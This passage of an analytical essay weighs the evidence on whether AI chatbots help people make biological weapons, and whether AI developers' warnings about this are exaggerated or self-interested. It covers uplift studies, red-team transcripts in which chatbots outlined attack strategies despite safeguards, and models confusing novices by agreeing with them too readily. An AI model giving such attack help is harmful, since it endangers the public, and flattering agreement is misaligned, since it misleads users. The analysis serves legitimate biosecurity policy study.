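Two studies published within weeks of each other compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a chatbot. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Three extra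 teams with different kinds of experience also used chatbots.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores differ. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 instead of 5.

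In RAND's exercise, teams with chatbots did not write significantly more viable plans for bioterrorism than teams without them, meaning that chance could explain any difference. None of the plans was much good. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post that quotes the results, gives the range as "somewhere between being untenable and problematic". But only four plans came from teams without a chatbot, so the exercise could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered much more than the chatbots did. They used models from the summer of 2023 and said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful.

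RAND announced that current language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin, thought the announcement might overstate the result, since RAND's exercise tested only the writing of plans.

The other study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used the internet alone. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, which covered five stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. The experts who scored the answers didn't know which participants had used the model.

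On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher. For completeness the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. The people with GPT-4 were no faster than the others. OpenAI also saw from the search histories that detailed material on dangerous agents was easier to find than it had expected, which gives some support to 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution.

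Neither organisation found a significant effect, but they described their results differently. RAND reported no increase in risk. OpenAI called its result "at most a mild uplift" and added that GPT-4 might improve experts' access to information about biological threats. A gain of less than one point on a ten-point scale, published with the numbers and the limitations, is weak advertising, though a critic could say that OpenAI chose the reading that flattered its product.

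ITIF described the two studies as an "about-face" by the experts and concluded that regulating in 2023 would have been a mistake. It was right about the most alarmist claims of that year, such as the Vox headline that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". But it also quoted Amodei's testimony among the claims that experts had since abandoned. He had been talking about models two to three years away, and a test of GPT-4 can't refute a forecast about its successors. RAND itself wrote that it was prudent to keep monitoring the technology.

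*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, June 2025) is the fullest sceptical review. It examined the published evidence on whether chatbots could give attackers information and help them plan, and whether specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, could help someone make a more dangerous agent. Its thirteen authors include academics and staff of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. It concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about current models.

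Peppin and colleagues found that most of the chatbot studies had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. They wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. That is slightly too strong, because their own table lists Anthropic's test of Claude 3 as showing "minor uplift" of unclear significance. Non-significant results from small studies are also weak evidence of no effect. An attack requires several steps, including getting materials, making the agent and spreading it. Peppin and colleagues' larger complaint, which is harder to answer, was that they knew of no experiment connecting better information to success at the later steps. They also wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the danger, which they considered a future risk and not an immediate threat.

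### What outsiders can learn from a company's tests

By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and its evidence included an uplift trial. Participants tried to plan the acquisition of a bioweapon, some with the internet alone and some with Claude. Those with Claude wrote much better plans, but an outsider can conclude little from such a result. Ho and Berg (2025) tried to interpret the scores in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. If 100% was the highest possible score, even a perfect plan would have been only a fourfold improvement, so no model could have reached that threshold.

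Perhaps the scale went above 100%. Anthropic didn't say, and it didn't publish the marking scheme. Keeping the marking scheme secret is reasonable, since a list of what makes a good plan would be useful to an attacker, but the range of possible scores wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg found many other gaps in information that wouldn't help an attacker, for instance in what companies disclosed about who did the red teaming and how hard the testers had tried to get a model to perform at its best. They concluded that readers mostly have to take the companies' results on trust.

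The complaint applies more strongly to the companies that don't warn. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found that Anthropic had reported the most biological tests, with ten different ones for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Tests by outsiders such as RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute help, but the results of some were published without naming the models, and outside testers may not see the newest models before release.

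Most of the tests that outsiders can inspect are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer marks. Ho and Berg found that models had approached the maximum score on nearly all the public biology benchmarks. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed around practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, which at first shocked the designers, who had meant the test to capture the unwritten knowledge that people gain in the lab. Jasper Götting, who works on the test at SecureBio, came to suspect that people call this knowledge "tacit" because no one person can hold all the pieces in mind without years of practice, whereas a model can.

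A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that fails written questions about virology is unlikely to be much help in making a bioweapon. A high score is ambiguous, because a person would still have to do the laboratory work. Ho and Berg judged that the companies' tests, taken together, did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. In the same article, they said Anthropic had been largely justified in switching on its safeguards, because the tests did not let it rule out the danger. These judgements are consistent, and most of the argument over exaggeration comes from people who consider only one of them.

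### Is information what stops attackers?

Lentzos and colleagues argue that a lack of information is mostly not the obstacle to making bioweapons. Bioweapons consist of living organisms, which change and are sensitive to handling, so developers have needed long periods of trial and error to learn to work with them. In their view, this skill is a greater barrier than getting the materials, and more governments and terrorist groups would have succeeded if knowledge from papers were enough. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

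Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, and almost none of the recipients attacks anyone. That suggests few people with the skill want to carry out an attack, but it doesn't show what would happen if people who wanted to attack gained the skill.

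In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue, against the sceptics, that safety tests which rely on the importance of tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue from this case that language models can describe in words much of what such a project needs. The case is evidence against the idea that only trained specialists can do difficult technical work, but the man did it without a chatbot, which suggests that a determined person could already find what he needed. He was also working with chemicals, which don't mutate, so the case may be a weaker guide to biological weapons.

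### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to testing both of 1a3orn's principles. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the study. Sentinel Bio funded it along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without any AI. The other 77 had the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.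 They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

That measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%), so the models gave no benefit by this measure.

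The rest of the results are a little more favourable to the models. The group that had models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group had got that far.

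Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not originally planned to do. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74, which would mean AI makes novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, and 2.62. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

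Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI lost some confidence in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it grew more certain that it would have helped. On one of the harder tasks, participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

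Critics can fairly use this result against the strongest version of the 2023 forecast. The trial was under way when Amodei's two-to-three-year window opened, and the best models then available did not fill in the missing pieces for beginners with a free laboratory and eight weeks. The trial is the best evidence there is on whether a chatbot could guide an untrained person through the whole process, and it counts against the idea.

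But the trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. The real rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### From mid-2025 to late 2026

Even a clearer null result would have applied only to the models of summer 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, and they mention newer models specialised in biology that make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

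The users will change too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. More practised users might get more help from the same model, although the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

AI systems are also beginning to operate other software. Peppin and colleagues argued for calm about specialised biological tools partly because they take expertise to use. A separate RAND report suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may let people with limited expertise use such tools successfully. If so, a study of people typing questions into a chatbot would not measure this effect.

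The trial also doesn't show how AI models affect people who already have training. Transformer reports that in red teaming by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced groups, so a study of undergraduates isn't evidence against it.

Better models won't necessarily produce more uplift. Watching someone do a procedure may still teach more than reading about it, however good the text becomes. The trial's participants also had an easier task than a real attacker would, because the organisers provided the building, equipment and supplies. Ho and Berg had foreseen that laboratory trials could overstate uplift by supplying the infrastructure, or understate it because paid volunteers have less time and determination than a terrorist. If a developer answers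 every null result by pointing to the next model, no finished trial can refute its claim, so impatience is reasonable. The answer is to repeat the trial, which Ho and Berg suggested doing about every six months.

### False, unproven and precautionary warnings

People who accuse the companies of exaggerating apply the charge to three kinds of warning. A false warning contradicts the evidence. An unproven warning is a claim that the available evidence can't establish. In a precautionary warning, a company says only that it can't rule out a danger and is acting as if the danger were real. Critics can rebut an unproven warning by asking for proof, but not a precautionary one, because the company has already admitted that it has none. They have to show instead that the company could have ruled out the danger, or that the precaution's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

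The table sorts the developers' main statements by their actual wording.

| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023: models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet; the effect is "likely small today" | Unproven | Controlled trials of the models of that time |
| Amodei, July 2023: a substantial risk that models fill in "all the missing pieces" in two to three years | Unproven forecast | Trials at the end of that period in which models still can't |
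| Anthropic, May 2025: the company can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 safeguards | Precautionary | Tests that do rule it out |
| OpenAI, July 2025: no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice, but a "High" rating anyway | Precautionary | Tests that do rule it out |
| OpenAI, December 2025: GPT-5.2 is "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm | Unproven | A trial with novices |
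| Anthropic, June 2026: Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" | Unproven | A trial with trained teams, some without the model |

The public evidence doesn't show any of these statements to be false. The two 2024 studies are consistent with Anthropic's remark that the effect was small in 2023, since both were too small to distinguish a slight effect from none. Amodei's forecast has held up worst, at least for novices, but he described a risk, not a certainty, and the trial tested only the start of the period his forecast covered. The claims closest to false came from outside the companies, such as the Vox headline and the MIT researchers' statement that their findings "suggest that LLMs will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible".

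OpenAI's public statements before the ChatGPT agent launch also claimed less than their reputation suggests. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the "High" level. Futurism quotes him as adding that "we're not yet in the world" of completely new biological threats, and that the company worried more about people copying what experts already know. His prediction came true within weeks, but only in the sense that OpenAI gave its own model the rating. It was unlikely to be wrong, because the decision was OpenAI's and its policy allows a "High" rating without definitive evidence.

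A precautionary warning gives readers very little information about a model if every release carries the same one. Models already score close to the maximum on biology benchmarks, high scores are ambiguous, and laboratory trials are slow and expensive. A company will therefore be unable to rule out the danger for almost any new model, whether it would help an attacker a lot or hardly at all. "We can't rule it out" was informative when Anthropic first wrote it, because earlier models had fallen clearly short on its tests.

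OpenAI defended its approach by saying it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Few critics are asking companies to wait. 1a3orn, Peppin and colleagues, and Ho and Berg all wanted better experiments, which a company can run while the precautions are in place. Anthropic was already funding longer studies of laboratory skill when it released Claude Opus 4.

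The warning about Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse as caution, because "can significantly uplift" is a factual claim. Anthropic's strongest evidence was the crop-disease exercise, which compared general biologists with teams that included specialists. That comparison is a suitable test of whether the model can replace a specialist, but all six teams had the model, so nobody knows how the general biologists would have done with only the internet. 1a3orn had already objected to the lack of an internet-only group in the 2023 experiments.

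## Whether an interested source makes a warning less credible

Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 rests largely on the company's own word. Outsiders can't rerun its tests, so they have to decide how far to believe a company that sells the model. Many critics say nobody should believe the claim because Anthropic profits from it.

Dismissing a warning because its source stands to gain comes close to the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it comes from. Suppose a window salesman says your window frames are rotten. His wish to sell you new ones doesn't affect whether they are. You can check by pushing a screwdriver into a frame, and after that his motive doesn't matter.

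Now suppose the frame is on the third floor and you can't reach it. You have only his word, so it makes sense to ask whether he would have said the same about a sound frame. A person's motive matters when you rely on their testimony, because it affects how likely they are to say something false, but it doesn't matter when they give an argument whose premises you can check yourself.

The developers' warnings include both testimony and arguments that others can check. When Amodei told senators in 2023 that chips and algorithms were improving quickly, they could check his figures elsewhere, so it would have been a fallacy to dismiss them because he ran an AI company. He also told them what Anthropic's six-month study had found, but the public had only his word for this, so his position was a fair reason for caution.

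### Discounting a warning with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. The example below uses it to compare a warning from a neutral source with the same warning from an interested one. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Before hearing any warning, a reader thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the danger is real, meaning that a certain model would give attackers substantial uplift. A neutral source, such as a laboratory with nothing to sell, would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. After the neutral source warns, the probability that the danger is real is:

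(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

An interested source would also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real. But a false alarm brings it publicity or helpful laws, so it would warn with probability 0.6 even if the danger were not real:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and each source would warn about 270 of those. The neutral source would also warn about 70 harmless models and the interested source about 420, so most of the interested source's warnings would be false alarms.

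The company's motive removes most of the warning's force, but the warning still raises the reader's estimate of the danger slightly, from 0.3 to 0.39. If the company warned equally often about harmless and dangerous models, the estimate would stay at 0.3. The motive therefore doesn't justify going from "they would say that anyway" to "so the models are safe". A warning would lower the estimate only if the company warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones. That could happen if its lawyers told it to keep quiet whenever a danger was real, but critics usually make a different accusation.

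Critics and defenders mostly disagree about how likely a company would be to issue a warning if the danger were not real. If that chance were 0.3, the warning would raise the reader's estimate that the danger is real to 0.56, but if it were 0.8, the estimate would barely rise, to 0.33.

The companies' past behaviour gives some idea of how likely a false alarm is. In September 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model only "medium" for the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025), an essay by researchers in bioterrorism and health intelligence, complains that news reports made even that rating sound alarming, although the help OpenAI described was fairly trivial. Like Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the rating is evidence that the companies don't always issue the strongest warning available.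 But for a precautionary warning that comes with every new flagship model, the chance of a false alarm is close to 1.

It is also a mistake to treat warnings as independent evidence when their sources share a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from the same exaggeration, so the second warning adds less than it would if they were independent. Two independent warnings, each with the interested source's probabilities, would raise the estimate to 0.49, so the estimate here should be lower.

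### Critics who also have something to sell

Reassurance from an interested source deserves the same discount. Suppose an interested critic calls the danger hype with probability 0.9 if it is not real and 0.6 if it is. A reader who starts with a 0.3 probability that the danger is real drops to 0.22 after hearing only this critic, but stays at 0.3 after hearing both the critic and the interested warning. So unless one of the parties gives reasons that other people can check, their disagreement is no guide to the danger.

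Yann LeCun has been an interested critic. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that OpenAI was ahead, "so the right thing to do is to slam the door behind you". MIT Technology Review's *Meta's AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023), which quotes him, noted that Meta had been slower than its competitors to release cutting-edge models. Because Meta was behind and published its models openly, it had an obvious reason to oppose rules that would shut out competitors.

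He kept up the attack while he was at Meta. In a Threads post reported by The Decoder, he wrote that Amodei must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex" if he feared AI and still built it. Mint's *Anthropic claims Claude helped hackers in first AI cyberattack* quotes his November 2025 post about Anthropic's cyberattack report, in which he feared that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Those models would have included Meta's Llama.

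LeCun left Meta late that year. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). The company builds "world models", which learn to predict events in the physical world, because LeCun thinks language models are a slow route to human-level AI. He no longer needs governments to tolerate Meta's language models, but his company benefits if investors think such models are weaker than their makers claim.

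In May 2026 he made the argument from motive, telling Axios "Don't listen to CEOs" because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". The remark, reported in Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* (2026), was about forecasts of job losses. He is right that CEOs have this interest, but as the founder of a rival company he also has an interest in playing down the power of their products.

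LeCun kept his low opinion of these warnings after changing employers, which suggests that he holds it sincerely and started a company because of it. The same is probably true of Amodei, who said in 2025 that he had co-founded Anthropic because he thought other companies' leaders were not sincere about their missions. Both men's beliefs seem to have come before the money, though the money can still make it harder for either of them to change his mind.

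In October 2026 LeCun made a different accusation. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling Amodei "completely deluded" and describing talk of AI killing everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". It would be odd for a skilled marketer to repeat such a bad campaign for three years, so his remarks weaken the charge that the warnings are meant to advertise the models' capabilities. However, he was talking about extinction and said nothing specific about pathogens.

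David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser, has offered both arguments and testimony. In August 2026 he called the federal oversight that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead. Rejecting that worry because an investor raised it would be a genetic fallacy, since you can assess the prediction without knowing what Sacks has invested in. It depends mainly on how long the tests would take and whether the law would make a company wait for the result before releasing a model. Anthropic's later draft bill wouldn't have required companies to wait.

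The same month, a critic named Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reports the remark, and that Sacks called the idea "hubristic". Readers can't check second-hand testimony from unnamed people, so here the motives of the people passing it on do matter.

Some of the defenders also have a stake. In October 2025 Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. The disclosure lets readers give his praise less weight, but they still have to make that adjustment themselves. Nolan reports that he also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI and criticised unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was not among those Hoffman praised, then endorsed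 Sacks in one word. Hoffman was vouching for the companies' character, which has little bearing on whether a model helps anyone make a weapon.

### Huang and Amodei

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, had a public dispute with Amodei in 2025. At a conference in Paris that June, he said Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). Huang was answering a question about Amodei's forecast that AI could replace half of all entry-level office jobs, not about biology.

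At the end of July, a podcast interviewer put a similar accusation to Amodei, that he thought only he could build AI safely and wanted to control the industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". An Nvidia spokesperson then criticised "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", and Anthropic responded by repeating its support for export controls. Anthropic had said earlier that Amodei never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, gives both companies' statements.

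Anthropic had the stronger argument because its earlier statement referred to a public record. Huang was describing another man's private beliefs, and Nvidia's statement didn't name a rule that would damage open-source developers. But a transparency standard could burden a rival more than Anthropic, so the record doesn't fully refute the charge.

Nvidia and Anthropic both had a lot of money at stake. The Business Times' *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, an opinion column from November 2026, explains that Nvidia could sell far more chips if many open-weight rivals to Anthropic thrived, while Amodei has to persuade customers that Claude is worth a much higher price. Amodei also wants stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, where Huang wants to keep selling them. The column adds that Anthropic, which floated on the stock market on 19 November, now has a duty to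 shareholders and may have to soften its approach to Washington. The flotation could therefore lead the company to make its warnings louder to impress investors, or quieter to placate the president.

Huang went further in a television interview in September 2026, calling messaging about AI's dangers "irresponsible" and "not grounded in fact". Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* reports that Huang dismissed the idea that humanity could be gone within a decade as "completely false". He also wanted no new AI regulation until someone had found a clear gap in existing law. Huang and LeCun are two of the best-known people to play down the risks, but Nvidia's investment in AMI Labs means they are not fully independent of each other. A reader who discounts Anthropic's agreement with OpenAI should also discount the agreement between Huang and LeCun, though those two disagree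 about much else.

The review of AI and biological risk by Peppin and colleagues should be discounted less, even though some of its authors work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. Those companies sell language models and would gain if governments worried less about them, and Ho and Berg had found no published biological testing from Mistral. But the review covers published studies, which other people can read. A biased reviewer could leave out inconvenient studies or describe them too favourably, and the review did describe one result slightly too strongly. Readers could spot that error from the review's own table, whereas they can't check Anthropic's private tests in this way.

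### Scientists and officials on the worried side

Most of the people discussed so far sell AI or invest in it. The New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists who don't sell AI had shared with the newspaper.

One of the scientists was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before its release. In the summer of 2025, the chatbot described to him how to carry out a biological attack. He said that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. The company later added some safeguards, which he thought insufficient. He couldn't name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't tell which model he was describing.

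Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 2023 he had filled test tubes with the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen after asking ChatGPT for help. A colleague took the test tubes to a White House meeting on biological risks. *How to solve AI biosecurity* identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector.

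Relman and Esvelt don't sell AI, but both have worked for companies that do. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both complained to a newspaper about inadequate safeguards, which seems unlikely if the work had made them eager to please the companies. Esvelt wants the industry to withhold more biological information and share it only with approved users.

A person with no money at stake can still raise false alarms. Esvelt has been warning about synthetic biology for years, so he was likely to warn about chatbots too, and the example's 0.1 chance of a false alarm may be too low for him. Biosecurity specialists in general also have some interest in their subject seeming important, since they compete for grants and government posts. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that it disclosed.

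To check the scientists' account, the reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that some chats could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

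The transcripts have the same weakness as the 2023 experiments. Nobody compared them with what the same scientists could have found without a chatbot, and most people wouldn't know to ask what Relman and Esvelt asked. The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of uplift.

The companies made this objection themselves. Google said that its biologists had reviewed the chats, which came from an earlier version of Gemini, and judged the information publicly available and harmless. An OpenAI spokesperson said that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that text which merely sounds plausible is very different from what a person would need in order to act.

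OpenAI gave a similar answer about a criminal case in India. Police in Gujarat had arrested a doctor, accusing him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. An investigator said the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had sought information already available online.

These replies are hard to reconcile with a strategy of constant alarm. A company that wanted to look dangerous at every opportunity would have agreed with Relman and accepted the free publicity from a major newspaper. All three companies instead played down the danger, using much the same argument that sceptics had used against them in 2023.

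The warnings could still be part of a subtler sales strategy. No company wants to be blamed for harm done by a product it already sells, but it may like customers to believe that the version without safeguards is formidable. It would then sound worried about the unrestricted model and calm about the public one, as would an honest company with a dangerous model and good safeguards. The companies' reassurances are also less credible because denying a risk protects them from lawsuits. By September, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic itself was reporting that it had blocked research that might have contributed to biological weapons.

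Some of the people who test models for governments are worried too. Steph Guerra, a biologist by training, worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national-security weaknesses. She now works at RAND. In a podcast published by RAND (2026) in October, she said that more people might be able to gain the expertise needed to create dangerous viruses. She described three risks: models could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone evade biosecurity controls, and help design agents that don't exist in nature. A report she led proposes nine layers of protection, because no single layer would be reliable.

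Guerra has seen more government evaluations than almost any critic and has no model to sell, so her concern deserves more weight than the same concern from Amodei. However, she mostly described what AI could make possible and gave no test results. RAND doesn't seem committed to raising alarm, since its 2024 exercise found that chatbots gave attack planners no significant help.

Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. LeCun attributes such fears to "paranoia". Distress is good evidence that people believe what they say, but they could still be wrong.

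Governments as a whole are less worried than their evaluators. The New York Times reports that US federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, and that several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch without being replaced. The White House said staff at several agencies were still working on biodefence. These cuts may reflect political priorities more than a judgement about AI models, so they are weak evidence that the danger is small.

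Wilcox (2026), in the partisan column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that an early backer of Anthropic also funds journalism about AI. LeCun points out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. That funder is aligned with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold diverse views. Shared funding could mean that donors shape what groups worried about AI say, or that they fund people who already agree with them.

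### Biologists who doubt that chatbots matter much

Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist who wrote a report on biosecurity, thinks models such as Claude have had a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity so far, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis of September 2026. He expects this could change as developers build models specifically for biology. He also approved of Anthropic's monitoring of requests for signs of dangerous intent, and said the company seemed to be trying to act responsibly if its account was accurate.

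Endy's doubts count for more because he isn't defending a rival product. He still has some stake in the question, since alarm about AI and biology could bring new restrictions on his field. He doubts that today's chatbots add much danger but still thinks that watching for misuse is sensible, which is awkward for people who think the warnings are a trick.

He worries more about models that learn directly from DNA and cells. In one experiment, a model called Evo 2 generated hundreds of thousands of new genomes for a family of viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses. Its developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI are best known for chatbots, so if the greater danger comes from specialised models, some of the public argument has been about the wrong products.

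The essay in The Decoder took a similar view in early 2025. It said that chatbots might give a terrorist group some ideas and a starting point, but little more, and it expressed more concern about specialised tools. It also said "we simply do not know" whether new AI systems made any real difference to an untrained person trying to obtain or create a pathogen. The essay came out a year and a half before Mythos 5, so its assessment of chatbots may be out of date.

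Other sceptics emphasise practical skill. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compares viruses to fine watches and asks whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it back together. Lentzos and her colleagues made much the same point about past attempts to develop biological weapons. On this view, a novice could get instructions from a chatbot and still be unable to follow them.

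Palacios told the New York Times that he was still concerned about AI in the hands of experienced people, and Kuhn's comment about skilled biologists suggests a similar concern. So the argument that hands-on skill is necessary is a good answer to worries about novices, but it has little bearing on well-resourced groups, which already have people who can do the laboratory work.

An anonymous biologist makes a harsher complaint in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post. The biologist accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that its models are competent at biology. Mechanize, a company that was advertising for software engineers, sponsored the post. Readers can't check the author's interests or expertise, so they should give the author's authority no weight. The demand for better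 public evidence doesn't depend on that authority, and more reputable critics have made it too.

The other common reason for doubt is historical. The United States and the Soviet Union both built up large stocks of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme after the treaty banning them came into force in 1975. Yet as far as is publicly known, such weapons have killed very few people since the Second World War. If even governments rarely managed to kill with them, a lone attacker with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better.

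Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult. He also thinks a chatbot offers a malicious user much more than a web search, because the user can keep asking questions and get help with whatever went wrong. If past plotters mostly failed for lack of skill, they were missing that kind of help, although a trainer in the same room would provide it better. If most of them gave up for other reasons, a better adviser would have changed little.

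## What the warnings cost the companies that give them

Defenders of the developers also answer the charge of self-interest by arguing that the warnings cost the companies money. A company that only wanted publicity could publish a frightening statement and carry on selling. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid for safeguards, refused to answer some of their customers' questions and published results that weakened their case.

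### Costly signals

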